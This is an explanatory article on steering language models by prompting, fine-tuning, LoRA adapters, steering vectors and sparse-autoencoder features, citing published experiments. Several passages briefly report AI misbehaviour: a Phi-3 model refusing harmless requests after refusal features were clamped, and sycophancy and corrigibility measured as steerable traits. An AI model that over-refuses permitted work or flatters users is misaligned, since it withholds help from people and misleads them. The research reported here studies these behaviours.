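# Representation engineering and fine-tuning as ways to make foundation models steerable

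## What steering a model means and where one can intervene

A foundation model is a large neural network trained on broad data and used for many purposes. Most research on steering concerns language models, which take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a probability for every possible next token. The model writes an answer by picking a token, appending it to the text and repeating the process. Steering such a model means changing what it tends to write, in a chosen direction, without building a new model. Steerability is how far and how reliably one can make that change.

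### Operators, users and the demands on a steering method

A business usually chooses the direction. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, defines "operators" as the companies and individuals that access the model through a programming interface, typically to build a product. Users are the people who type into the conversation. Operators mostly give instructions in the system prompt, standing text that precedes the conversation and that users often cannot see. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) calls operators "developers." They write developer messages, while "system" messages come from OpenAI itself. A developer's instructions override a user's, and OpenAI's own rules override both. OpenAI says it aims to "maximize steerability and control for users and developers" within fixed limits.

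Suppose an online shop uses a language model to answer customers' questions. The operator wants short, formal answers, such as two sentences on the return policy with no small talk. A month later, after reading customer surveys, the operator decides that answers should be warm and detailed. The products and policies have not changed, so the model has to write differently but still get the return period right.

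A steering method for this shop must make the answers short and formal, keep them that way on inputs unlike those the operator tested, and change little else. If the model also starts misquoting refund deadlines, that is a side effect, meaning a change nobody asked for. *Claude's Constitution* says that training Claude on even quite narrow behaviour "often has broad effects" on the model's picture of itself. Its example is a rule to recommend professional help whenever emotional topics come up, even where that does not serve the person. It warns that a model trained on this rule could come to care more about covering itself than about the person's needs. The document presents this as Anthropic's current understanding and cites no experiment for it.

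Researchers call inputs in-distribution when they resemble the examples behind an intervention, and out-of-distribution when they do not. "Out-of-distribution" covers at least four different shifts, and a method can survive one of them and fail another:

- New prompts: the task stays the same and the wording changes. Customers ask about returns in phrases the operator never tried, or the operator rewrites some other part of the system prompt.
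- New tasks: the assistant that answered formally about returns now has to draft a letter to a courier.
- New languages: the operator built the method from English examples, and a customer writes in Polish.
- Reversed or conflicting instructions: the shop wants the opposite style after a month, or a user asks for a long, chatty explanation while the operator's instruction demands two lines.

Shifts can also occur together, which may make it unclear what counts as success. Anthropic discusses an operator who writes "Respond only in formal English" and a user who then writes in French. The operator may have wanted English specifically, or may have wanted only formality and not considered French speakers. If the system prompt doesn't make this clear, Anthropic suggests that Claude might answer formally in both languages. A written instruction leaves room for such interpretation, but a change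 inside the network that pushes every answer towards formality applies regardless of who asked for what, unless someone makes it conditional.

### How a transformer computes, and three places to act

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks made of a stack of similar layers. The model first converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the width of the model (4,096 is a common width for models of about eight billion parameters). Each layer then adds something to that vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step as follows, leaving out a rescaling operation called layer normalisation:

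$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$. The attention module (Attn) brings in information from other token positions, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each position separately. The running sum is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is called an activation. The model converts the vector after the last layer into probabilities for the next token.

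The residual stream at any layer equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier modules. This matters for steering because if an engineer adds a vector at layer 15, it stays in the sum. Every later layer receives it, along with whatever the layers in between compute from it. Attention also carries its effects to later tokens.

An answer therefore depends on the text that goes in, on the weights (the learned numbers inside the attention and MLP modules), and on the activations that the network computes from both. An operator can act on any of these. The shop can add a sentence to the prompt. It can continue training the model, so that the weights themselves favour formal answers. Or it can leave prompt and weights alone and edit the activations while the model runs, in the simplest case with

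$$\tilde{h}_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is a steering vector and $\alpha$ the steering strength. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, list two further places: the decoding step, where a program picks tokens from the model's probabilities, and the token embeddings, where training can produce a "soft prompt" of vectors that correspond to no actual words.

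The three main places to intervene differ in what the operator needs and how easily the operator can change the intervention later. Anybody with access to a model can write a prompt and change it by rewriting a sentence. An operator can undo a steering vector by setting $\alpha$ to zero, but using one requires control of the running network, which few operators who rent a model have. This is one reason most published experiments use open models, often small ones, whose weights anyone can download. A change to the weights lasts until somebody trains the model again or restores the old weights. Some providers sell fine-tuning as a service.

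The case for steering with one fixed vector depends on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents a concept such as formality as a direction in activation space. If this is right, adding a multiple of that direction moves the output towards the concept, and projecting an activation onto it measures roughly how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues find support for a weak version of the hypothesis, in which some concepts work this way, but also counterexamples to the strong version, in which all concepts do. They therefore regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings.

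The field has two names, both from 2023. In August, Turner and colleagues introduced "activation engineering" for changing a trained model's activations as it runs (at inference time) to control its output. In October, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) proposed a wider programme in *Representation Engineering*. Following one view in cognitive neuroscience, they focused on patterns of activity across populations of neurons rather than on individual neurons and their connections. Their programme has two parts: reading, which locates a concept in the activations and can serve to monitor it, and control, which changes it. They used "activation engineering" for the narrower practice of applying vectors to a model with frozen weights, and they added methods that tune representations by training. The distinction has since weakened, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*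 (2026) treats the two as names for a single field.

### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning means further training of a model that already works. In supervised fine-tuning, the operator collects pairs of an input $x$ and a desired output $y$, for instance a thousand customer questions with short formal replies. Training starts from the existing weights and adjusts them to maximise

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P_\Phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

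where $\Phi$ stands for all the weights and $y_t$ for the $t$-th token of the desired reply. For each token the model computes a probability, given the question and the part of the reply that comes before, and training raises that probability. Nothing in the formula separates the tone of a reply from its other properties. If the formal replies in the data also never offer a refund, training will favour refusing refunds too.

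Preference training uses comparisons instead of example answers, which suits an operator who finds it easier to recognise a warm answer than to write one. A person, or another language model acting as judge, picks the better of two answers to the same question. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer first fits a reward model $r$ to these choices, so that the probability of preferring answer $y^+$ to answer $y^-$ is $\sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The developer then trains the language model to write answers with a high reward, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation adjusts the language model's weights directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model, to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

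Full fine-tuning changes every weight and leaves the operator with a complete second model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, put the size of such a copy at 350 gigabytes for GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion parameters. Their alternative, low-rank adaptation, freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains a small correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has size $d \times r$ and $A$ has size $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. For an input $x$, the layer computes $W_0x + BAx$, with a constant scaling factor on the second term. Training starts with random values in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so the adapter initially changes nothing. The method is based on the hypothesis that adapting a model to a task requires only a low-rank change to its weights. In the LoRA paper's experiments on models from RoBERTa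 up to GPT-3, LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on average. The tests covered only the tasks the models were trained for, such as classifying sentences or turning questions into database queries, so they did not measure side effects.

Adapters are useful to an operator whose wishes change because they can be removed. Hu and colleagues point out that one can merge $BA$ into the weights, so that the model runs no slower than before, and later subtract it and add another pair $B'A'$. The shop could keep a formal adapter and a warm one and switch between them. With rank 4 and only two kinds of attention matrix adapted, a GPT-3 adapter took 35 megabytes. A hundred variants therefore needed about 354 gigabytes, including the shared model, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. However, a provider with many customers that merges adapters into the weights cannot easily batch requests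 that need different ones.

Full fine-tuning can alter all 16,777,216 numbers in a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix. An adapter of rank $r$ needs $r$ times the sum of the matrix's two dimensions. At rank 8, the setting in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), that is 8 × 8,192 = 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 per cent of the matrix's size. A steering vector for a model of this width has 4,096 numbers. The gap between adapters and steering vectors widens over a whole model, because operators usually adapt several matrices in every layer and may add a steering vector at only one layer. Adapting two such matrices in each of 32 layers at rank 8 means training about 4.2 million numbers.

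A steering vector has fewer parameters than an adapter, which makes it less flexible but not necessarily weaker. The adapter's contribution $BAx$ varies with the input, whereas $\alpha v$ is the same for every input. A large $\alpha$ can still make $\alpha v$ outweigh everything else in the residual stream.

### Why prompting is the baseline

Turner and colleagues call prompt engineering "the most obvious way to steer a model", and for most operators it also takes the least effort, since it needs no training data or access to the network's internals. The instruction is in plain language, so a colleague can read and understand it. Developers also train their models to follow such instructions. OpenAI, for example, publishes a ranking of instructions and trains its models to apply it. If one sentence in the system prompt gets the shop the formal answers it wants, the shop has no reason to accept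 the extra work and possible side effects of editing activations or weights. Any other method therefore has to do something that a good prompt does not, such as working more reliably when inputs differ from those it was developed on, or changing less of the model's other behavior.

Some methods could plausibly improve on prompting. Prompts have limited reliability, as Turner and colleagues note, and they take up space in every request. Turner and colleagues also argue that some behaviours may be impossible to produce with any prompt. In their thought experiment, a model trained to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians may contain the machinery for both eloquence and mathematics. It will still correctly give eloquent mathematics a low probability, because nobody in its training data wrote any. Adding vectors might activate both at once. This argument has less force for the support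 assistant, since formal and friendly customer letters are both common in ordinary text.

When a method is compared with prompting, the strength of the prompt matters as much as the strength of the method. Turner and colleagues compared ways of making text less toxic, partly using figures from earlier work. The language model OPT scored 0.134 for toxicity with no intervention. A steering vector lowered the score to 0.112, but a prompt raised it to 0.200. However, OPT is a plain text predictor that was not trained to follow instructions. For the newer LLaMA-3, they reported that steering lowered the score from 0.114 to 0.108, but gave no result for a prompt. An operator choosing a method today needs a comparison with a carefully written system prompt, on a model that does follow instructions. The methods can also be combined, so a vector or an adapter can still be worth using if it improves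 on what the prompt already achieves.

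## Finding a direction from contrasting examples

Any vector of the right dimension can serve as $v$ in the formula $h_\ell + \alpha v$, so most of the work in steering is finding a useful one. Researchers usually do this by running the model on texts that show a trait and texts that lack it, then taking the direction in which the two sets of activations differ. If the texts differ only in the trait, subtracting one set of activations from the other cancels what they share.

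### The basic procedure

To get a formality vector, the online shop could write pairs of replies to the same customer questions, one formal and one casual. It runs the model over each reply and records the residual stream activation at one layer, either at a chosen token or averaged over the tokens. Let $a_1, \dots, a_n$ be the activations from the formal replies and $b_1, \dots, b_m$ those from the casual ones. The difference in means is

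$$v = \frac{a_1 + \dots + a_n}{n} - \frac{b_1 + \dots + b_m}{m}$$

Computing it requires no training, only one pass of the model over each text.

Suppose a toy model's activations have three numbers instead of 4,096. Two formal replies give (2, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 2), with mean (3, 1, 1). Two casual replies give (1, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0), with mean (1, 2, 0). Subtracting the casual mean from the formal mean gives $v$ = (2, −1, 1). To make new replies more formal, the shop adds a multiple of $v$ at the same layer while the model writes. At strength 0.5, the activation (1, 2, 0) becomes (2, 1.5, 0.5).

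The same vector can also measure formality or remove it. The dot product $h \cdot v$ is 3 and 9 for the formal replies and 1 and −1 for the casual ones, so any threshold between 1 and 3 tells them apart. To remove the direction, the shop subtracts the activation's projection onto $v$:

$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{v \cdot v}\, v$$

For (3, 1, 1), both dot products equal 6, so removing the component along $v$ gives (3, 1, 1) − (2, −1, 1) = (1, 2, 0). This removal changes an activation more when its component along $v$ is larger, whereas a negative steering strength shifts every activation by the same amount.

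In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) turned this procedure into a standard method. They used questions with two possible answers, labelled A and B. Each question appeared twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that showed the behaviour and once by the other letter, so the two prompts in a pair differed by a single token. They recorded the activation at that token. Turner and colleagues had used one pair of prompts per vector, but Panickssery and colleagues averaged over hundreds, which reduces the noise from any single pair.

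The layer and the strength still have to be chosen. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer with strengths of −1 and 1 and measured the effect on 50 questions that they had not used to build the vector. The effect was largest around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, and at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion version. Raising the strength too far made the text worse, so they kept to a moderate range. During generation they added the vector at every token after the user's prompt.

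Strengths from different papers are hard to compare, because the effect of $\alpha$ depends on the length of $v$ and on the size of the activations at that layer. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) therefore scaled each vector to the typical length of an activation at the layer, so a strength of 0.5 means a push half as long as a typical activation. An LLM judge (a language model that grades answers) rated the steered text from 0 to 2 on each of three things: the trait, relevance to the prompt and fluency. The score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which penalised fluent answers without the trait as well as answers that showed the trait but were garbled by too much strength. Over more than a thousand traits, the best setting averaged between 1.18 and 1.27 on three models of eight to nine billion parameters.

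The first results for contrastive activation addition looked strong. In Llama 2 13B Chat, the average probability of the answer that showed corrigibility (accepting correction or changes from developers) rose from 0.57 to 0.83 at strength 1 and fell to 0.45 at strength −1. But steering had little effect on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The average probability of the sycophantic answer fell from 0.63 to 0.60 at strength 1 and to 0.56 at strength −1. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) then applied the method to 40 datasets and two models in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They found many behaviours nearly impossible to steer this way, and even for the steerable ones, the effect varied widely between inputs.

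### Other ways to compute the direction

Inference-time intervention, which came out half a year before contrastive activation addition, acts on attention heads. Each head in an attention module produces a short vector, and the module combines these vectors and adds the result to the residual stream. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Inference-Time Intervention* to make models more truthful, and they suspected that only some heads mattered for this. For every head, they trained a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the head's output, using learned weights, and converts it into a probability. The training data came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, rearranged into 5,918 question-answer pairs in which the answer is either true or false. Many probes did no better than chance on answers held out from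 training, but the best reached 83.3 per cent accuracy.

They then picked the $K$ heads with the most accurate probes and added $\alpha s \hat{v}$ to each one's output, where $\hat{v}$ points from the mean of the false answers to the mean of the true ones and $s$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction. Heads whose activations vary more along it therefore get a larger shift. They searched over settings and chose $K = 48$ and $\alpha = 15$. Because the shift is the same at every token, an engineer can add it to the bias terms of the attention modules, and the edited model then runs as fast as the original.

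On Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA model trained to follow instructions, the method raised the TruthfulQA score from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent. This score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, because a model could otherwise get a perfect score by always replying that it has no comment. The gains were smaller on questions from other sources. With the same directions and settings, LLaMA-7B's score rose from 46.6 to 51.3 per cent on real search queries and from 89.6 to 91.1 per cent on trivia questions. On TruthfulQA, when both approaches used 5 per cent of the questions, LLaMA-7B scored 49.5 per cent with solved examples in its prompt and 43.5 per cent with the method.

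Zou and colleagues used a different method, linear artificial tomography (LAT), which they modelled on brain scanning. For a concept such as honesty, they place a text in a template that instructs the model to consider the amount of honesty in it and ends just before the answer. For a behaviour such as lying, they run the same task under two instructions, one that calls for the behaviour and one that does not. They then record the activations and fit a linear model to them. According to the survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), the linear model is in practice either a supervised probe or principal component analysis (PCA) of the differences between activations. PCA finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most.

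In the toy example the two pairwise differences are (1, 0, 0) and (3, −2, 2). Their average is (2, −1, 1), the same $v$ as before. Their first principal component, computed without centring, points along roughly (2, −1.26, 1.26), because PCA uses squares, which give the longer difference more weight. PCA also finds a line without identifying which end corresponds to the trait, so the researcher has to choose the sign separately. PCA is useful because it can work without labels. Zou and colleagues reported that their unsupervised methods beat a model's plain accuracy on TruthfulQA by 18.1 percentage points and outperformed all earlier methods.

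LAT has performed less well in later comparisons. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-8B towards personality traits. The difference in means scored 77.2 out of 100, and a vector in the style of Zou and colleagues scored 71.8. A different use of PCA, which takes the main components of the trait examples alone, scored 81.2, but it fell below both on Gemma-2-9B, so none of the three methods was best on both models.

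Recursive feature machines, which Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, applied to language models, replace the linear model with a nonlinear one and still end with a single direction per layer. The first step fits a predictor $f$ that estimates the label of an activation from the labels of nearby training activations. The second step computes the gradient of $f$ at each training activation, which is the direction in which a small move would change the prediction fastest, and averages the gradients into a matrix:

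$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x_i)\, \nabla f(x_i)^\top$$

The procedure then returns to the first step with a new measure of distance, $\sqrt{(x-z)^\top M (x-z)}$, under which two activations are far apart mainly if they differ in ways that affected the prediction. After a few rounds, the leading eigenvector of $M$ becomes the steering vector. Beaglehole and colleagues compute one vector for each layer and add these vectors at all or nearly all layers. As few as 64 labelled prompts can be enough, and the labels can be grades, such as star ratings. Using rated appliance reviews, they found a direction that moved a model's own reviews gradually from one end of the scale to the other.

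The added complexity helps with some tasks but not others. When Beaglehole and colleagues steered two models to rewrite Python programs in JavaScript, recursive feature machines scored best, and steering with PCA produced no valid programs. When they steered the models to translate between human languages, all the methods did about equally well.

The journal *Science* published the work in February 2026, by which time the team had extended it to 512 concepts in five classes: fears, moods, personas, fields of expertise and fondness for particular places. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* describes training on 100 prompts related to a concept and 100 unrelated ones. In a follow-up called *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan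 (2026) showed that success depends heavily on which token the activation is read from, a choice that the earlier papers had mostly fixed by hand. Every prompt to Llama 3.1 8B ends with the same few formatting tokens. Reading at the marker that opens the assistant's header gave working vectors for 75 per cent of fears, while reading two tokens later, at the marker that closes it, gave them for only 10 per cent. For moods, the closing marker worked better, at 99 per cent compared with 73 per cent for the opening one. Other ways of computing the vector showed a similar dependence on the token.

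Davarmanesh and colleagues addressed this problem by using the model's attention to choose which token to measure. Their positive prompts start with an instruction, such as to play someone who is afraid of marriage. At each layer, they chose the token that attends most to this instruction, because they expected the concept to be most active there. This raised the share of the 512 concepts they could steer from 49.3 to 78.2 per cent. They then replaced the yes-or-no labels with the amount of attention to the instruction, since an instruction about fear of snakes matters more when the question is about fears than when it is about the colour of the sky. This raised the share to about 95 per cent. Many concepts had seemed absent from the model, or not linear, only because they were measured at the wrong token.

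### Why a direction that detects a trait need not control it

All these methods choose $v$ because it separates two sets of texts or varies strongly between them. Steering, however, requires a direction that changes what the model writes next. Beaglehole and colleagues consider it an open question why directions that distinguish texts so often also steer the model. For example, English and Chinese are easy to distinguish by script alone, and there is no obvious reason why a vector found by classifying them should make a model translate.

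The toy example shows how a vector can detect formality but fail to increase it. The model only reads the four replies, so $v$ records how its activations differ between formal and casual text. What the model writes depends on how the later layers use the activation. Suppose they make formal words more likely in proportion to the activation's third number minus its first. Adding $\alpha v$ changes this quantity by $\alpha(1 - 2) = -\alpha$, so the vector that sorted all four replies correctly makes the model less formal.

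In 2023, Li and colleagues compared two directions for pushing the activations of each selected head. The probe's weights, which are the best direction for classifying answers, raised the TruthfulQA score from 30.5 per cent to 34.8. The line between the mean activations for true and false answers raised it to 42.3, and a random direction raised it to 31.2. The first two directions differ because a probe also takes account of noise. If both classes form bell-shaped clouds with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best separating direction is $\Sigma^{-1}v$ rather than $v$, the difference between the means. A probe therefore gives extra weight to directions with little noise, even where the two means lie close together. That helps with classification, but a push in such a direction may not move a false answer's activation anywhere near those of true answers.

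Difference-in-means vectors can also fail by detecting a concept well but pushing the model's behaviour away from it. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, searched for such inverted vectors in attention heads. They measured detection by the AUC, the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). One vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen 2.5 14B had an AUC of 0.97, yet the more of it they added, the less often the model preferred the wealth-seeking answer. They found inverted vectors for all five concepts they tested in each of three models, which ranged from 7 to 14 billion parameters. The total of 45 shows that inversion is widespread, but not what share of all vectors is inverted, because they searched for three inverted vectors per model and concept.

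Inverted vectors have a detectable effect on later layers. When Torop and colleagues added an ordinary vector to one head, later heads that also detect the concept registered more of it, whereas adding an inverted vector made them register less. The sign of the average response alone correctly classified 82 per cent of 90 vectors, and the test needs only a set of questions, with no generated answers. They then applied the test to inference-time intervention, which pushes all selected heads towards the concept, and reversed the push wherever the result was negative. Results improved in 27 of 30 comparisons, by between 0.9 and 138 per cent, and all three exceptions involved Qwen. The original method had apparently been pushing some heads the wrong way, which may partly explain why it worked so unevenly for other researchers.

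Torop and colleagues treat the later heads' response as a symptom of inversion and do not settle its cause. They also tested only attention heads, so it is unknown how often vectors in the residual stream are inverted. Even when a vector has a high detection score, an operator still needs to test it by generating text at several strengths, including negative ones.

A direction can also steer well but detect poorly. Across 11 tasks, *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) found that directions learned by representation fine-tuning, which trains a small edit to the activations while the weights stay frozen, were effective for steering but unreliable as detectors. Directions from recursive feature machines worked well for both. An operator who also wants to monitor a trait therefore can't assume that a trained steering direction will measure it.

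### What the choice of examples does to the vector

A direction depends as much on the second side of the contrast as on the first. Contrasting formal replies with casual ones will give one vector, and contrasting them with friendly ones will give another. Scherbakov and colleagues therefore define each direction by a concept and its opposite. They specified 1,036 such pairs with one sentence each and had language models write the examples, as work on "persona vectors" had done for character traits. For each pair, the models wrote 1,000 stories per side in five languages and ten genres. Each story was matched with one from the other side that started from the same setup. This cost about 48 cents per pair.

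This collection made it possible to measure how many examples a vector needs. With eight stories per side, the vectors separated new stories well, with a median AUC between 0.81 and 0.93 depending on the model. But two vectors for the same pair, built from different sets of eight stories per side, had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). With 128 stories per side the similarity rose to at least 0.91, and with 500 it was above 0.99. A few examples can therefore produce a good detector even when its direction still depends heavily on which examples were used, which is another reason not to judge a steering vector by its detection score.

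Varied examples seem to help. When Scherbakov and colleagues left one language or genre out of the data, the resulting vectors still detected the trait in it almost perfectly. However, they tested detection on stories by the same two generator models, which gives little evidence of whether a vector built from English examples can steer a Polish reply.

Any other difference between the two sets of examples also goes into the vector. If the shop's formal examples are mostly about refunds and its casual ones about shoe sizes, the formality vector will partly be a refund vector. To produce this error on purpose, Xenos and colleagues built steering vectors for ten concepts, first from examples with a natural mix of topics and then from equally large sets in which about 90 per cent came from one group of topics. The skewed vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the direction of the topic.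 They had a steering score of 0.306 on a scale up to 2, compared with 0.565 for the vectors built from the natural mix.

Projection can repair the damage if the unwanted feature is known. Xenos and colleagues replaced $v$ by $v - (u \cdot v)\,u$, where $u$ is the topic direction scaled to length 1, and the score recovered to 0.583. Operators often don't know which unwanted features the examples share, so Xenos and colleagues also propose keeping only the directions in which examples of the target concept vary more than examples of the other concepts do. This method needs examples of several other concepts but no topic labels, and it gave a score of 0.543.

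Balanced data does not remove every bias. In the multiple-choice format of Panickssery and colleagues, a dataset in which A is usually the desired answer would yield a vector for the letter A. Tan and colleagues prevented this by randomly assigning the letters, or "Yes" and "No" in datasets that used those answers. The vectors still worked better when the desired answer had a particular letter or word, which varied by dataset. Since the examples were balanced, the remaining bias must come from how the model responds to steering. A shop that wants formal correspondence would do better to test the vector on correspondence than on multiple-choice questions.

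Datasets meant to capture the same behaviour can produce very different vectors. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) built seven vectors for whether a model complies with requests or declines them, using the same formula, the same layer and 128 examples per side for each. They measured how often each vector could change the model's response at some strength, in both directions. On Tülu-3-8B, an open model with published training data, the rate ranged from 0.73 to 0.99. The best vector came from data used to fine-tune the model, and Bodin and colleagues argue that such data is the natural source for a steering vector.

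Their own control weakens that explanation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which as far as anyone knows was trained on none of the seven datasets, gave almost the same ranking, with the same datasets first and last. On Tülu, a dataset from outside its training data came second. The quality of the examples probably matters more than whether the model has seen them before, so an operator without access to the training data can get most of the benefit by building vectors from several datasets and comparing them on held-out prompts.

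## Steering with features found without labels

The methods described so far start from examples sorted by trait. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations on ordinary, unlabelled text, and researchers work out afterwards what the directions mean. If the dictionary contains a direction for formality, the online shop can look it up instead of collecting formal and casual replies. If the shop later wants warmer replies, it can check the same dictionary for a warmth direction.

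### Training the dictionary and naming its entries

A sparse autoencoder is a small network, separate from the language model, that takes in an activation $h$ and tries to reproduce it. Its encoder turns the activation into a long list of numbers $z$, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = b_d + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list is usually much longer than the activation, and each position $i$ in it is called a feature. The number $z_i$ measures how active the feature is, and $d_i$ is its decoder direction, a vector with as many entries as the activation. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2024) extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model.

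Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise the following quantity, here in the form that *Steering LLMs?* (2026) gives:

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_0$$

The squared error penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The sparsity penalty $\|z\|_0$ counts the nonzero features, and $\lambda$ sets how much each one adds to the loss. Gradient descent cannot minimize this count directly because it changes in jumps, so developers use smoother substitutes such as the sum of the $z_i$.

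The penalty pushes the autoencoder toward directions that can describe each activation with few features. In the toy model from the previous section, formal replies had the mean activation (3, 1, 1), casual ones had (1, 2, 0), and the formality vector was (2, −1, 1). Describing (3, 1, 1) takes three features if the dictionary consists of the three axes, but only two, each with a value of 1, if it contains (1, 2, 0) and (2, −1, 1). If many activations share this structure, training will tend to find the formality direction even though nobody has labelled any replies as formal.

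Researchers steer with the decoder directions. *Steering LLMs?* points out that the decoder describes what a feature contributes to the activation, whereas the encoder's weights, like a probe's, are partly shaped by noise.

The features come without names, so researchers usually collect the passages on which a feature is most active and have a language model summarise what they have in common. The best-known example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic reported in 2024 that it became active when the model encountered a mention or a picture of the bridge, and that the model's replies began to focus on the bridge when researchers turned the feature up. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, the feature also responded to discussions of the bridge in languages including Japanese, Chinese and Greek. The demonstration was vivid, but it covered only one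 feature with an obvious effect and did not measure what else had changed.

### Adding a direction or clamping a feature

An engineer can use $d_i$ like any other steering vector and add $\alpha d_i$ to the residual stream. The alternative is to clamp the feature, which means fixing its activity at a chosen value $\alpha$ whatever the input. If the engineer keeps the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, clamping feature $i$ amounts to

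$$h' = h + (\alpha - z_i)\, d_i$$

The shift is therefore large where the feature is inactive and zero where it already has the value $\alpha$. The earlier direction (2, −1, 1) has the value 1 in the formal activation (3, 1, 1) and 0 in the casual activation (1, 2, 0). Clamping it to 3 moves both to (7, −1, 3). Adding the direction at strength 3 also moves the casual activation there, but moves the formal one to (9, −2, 4). Clamping thus avoids pushing already formal text past the chosen value, and clamping to zero switches a feature off. Clamping requires running the encoder on every token, whereas addition needs only the one vector.

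Clamping can still have side effects. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. Clamping features connected with refusing harmful requests made the model also refuse harmless ones and lowered its benchmark scores.

### What a label leaves out

A label based on strongly activating passages may not fit the feature's weaker activations. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that most of the Golden Gate feature's activations are unrelated to the bridge. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the feature for monitoring, but it matters less for steering, which raises the feature towards the activation range that the label was based on.

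The larger problem for steering is that detecting a concept does not guarantee control over it, which is also true of directions found from contrasting examples. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in the input text, from output features, which have an understandable effect on the output text. They argue that sparse autoencoders steer well with the right features, but that the usual method of selecting features by the tokens that activate them is a poor way to find those.

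Looking at the words a feature promotes helps but can mislead. A later article in Transformer Circuits Thread describes ten groups of three to five features with similar-looking descriptions. In each group, only one feature steered the model on a given prompt. For a prompt asking for the colour of a sapphire, three features seemed to be about blue, judging by the words they promoted most, but the passages that activated one of them were not specifically about blue.

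The sparse autoencoder with the most interpretable features may not be the best one for steering. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) compared 90 sparse autoencoders on three language models and found a gap between how interpretable their features were and how well they steered the models.

Even an accurate label may hold only at some steering strengths. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single direction that steered a model towards four different tasks depending on the strength. He also trained two vectors that steered towards separate tasks when used alone but produced a third, unrelated behaviour when added together. Hewitt optimised these vectors to act this way, so they show that a direction's effect can change with strength, but not how often this happens with dictionary features. He sees no reason to regard directions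 from sparse autoencoders as more natural than his own. An operator who combines a formality feature with a brevity feature should test the combination as well as each feature alone.

### Effects on other behaviour and on accuracy

Five months after the Golden Gate demonstration, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured the side effects of steering. The researchers chose 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political ideology and added each at nine strengths from −20 to 20. They tested general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and with questions about biomedical research. They tested bias with BBQ, a benchmark covering nine kinds of social bias, and with multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration.

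Steering at strengths between −5 and 5 did little harm to MMLU accuracy. Outside that range, accuracy fell sharply, in some cases until the model was unusable. The same range held for all 29 features, which surprised the researchers. The accuracy figures were noisy because they came from ten sampled answers per question, so the study could have missed small losses within the range.

Within the safe range, some features did what their labels suggested. Raising "Multiple perspectives and balance" to 5 lowered the overall bias score by about 3 per cent and the score for age bias by 17 per cent, with no loss of accuracy on the benchmark. But raising "Gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased gender bias by 10 per cent and age bias by 13 per cent. Anthropic's automated labels described the topic of the texts that activated a feature but did not indicate whether strengthening it would increase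 or reduce bias.

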